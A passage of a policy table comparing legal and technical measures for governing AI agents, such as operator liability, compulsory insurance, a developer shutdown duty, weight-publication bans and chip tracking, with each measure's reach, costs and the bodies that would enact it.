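| Negligence claims against operators | Careless agents whose operators the victim can find and sue | Long lawsuits; victims bear losses that careful operators cause | Nobody; courts can already hear them |
| Strict liability for operators | Some risky use, even by careful operators | Burden on hobbyists; more reason to stay anonymous | A legislature or, in some countries, the courts |
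| Compulsory insurance | Risky use by operators who can't pay damages | Premiums, and checks on who is insured | A legislature, insurers, and websites or providers that check |
| AI Act duties for private users | Some undisclosed or badly supervised agents | Paperwork for millions of harmless users | EU governments and the European Parliament |
| Workplace bans like China's | Agents on an employer's computers and network | Loss of useful tools | The employer, or the government that directs it |
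| Shutdown duty for developers | Copies that the developer controls | Compliance work for developers | One legislature with jurisdiction over the developer |
| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | New downloads of the models it covers | Less competition, research and private use | All countries with developers able to make such models |
| Tracking of large chip clusters | Secret training of dangerous new models | Monitoring, inspections and limits on research | The United States, China and their allies, plus the chip makers |
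| No sales of capable chips to small buyers | Some future home agents, over several years | Dependence on cloud companies; harm to gamers and small laboratories | Chip makers and the governments that regulate them |
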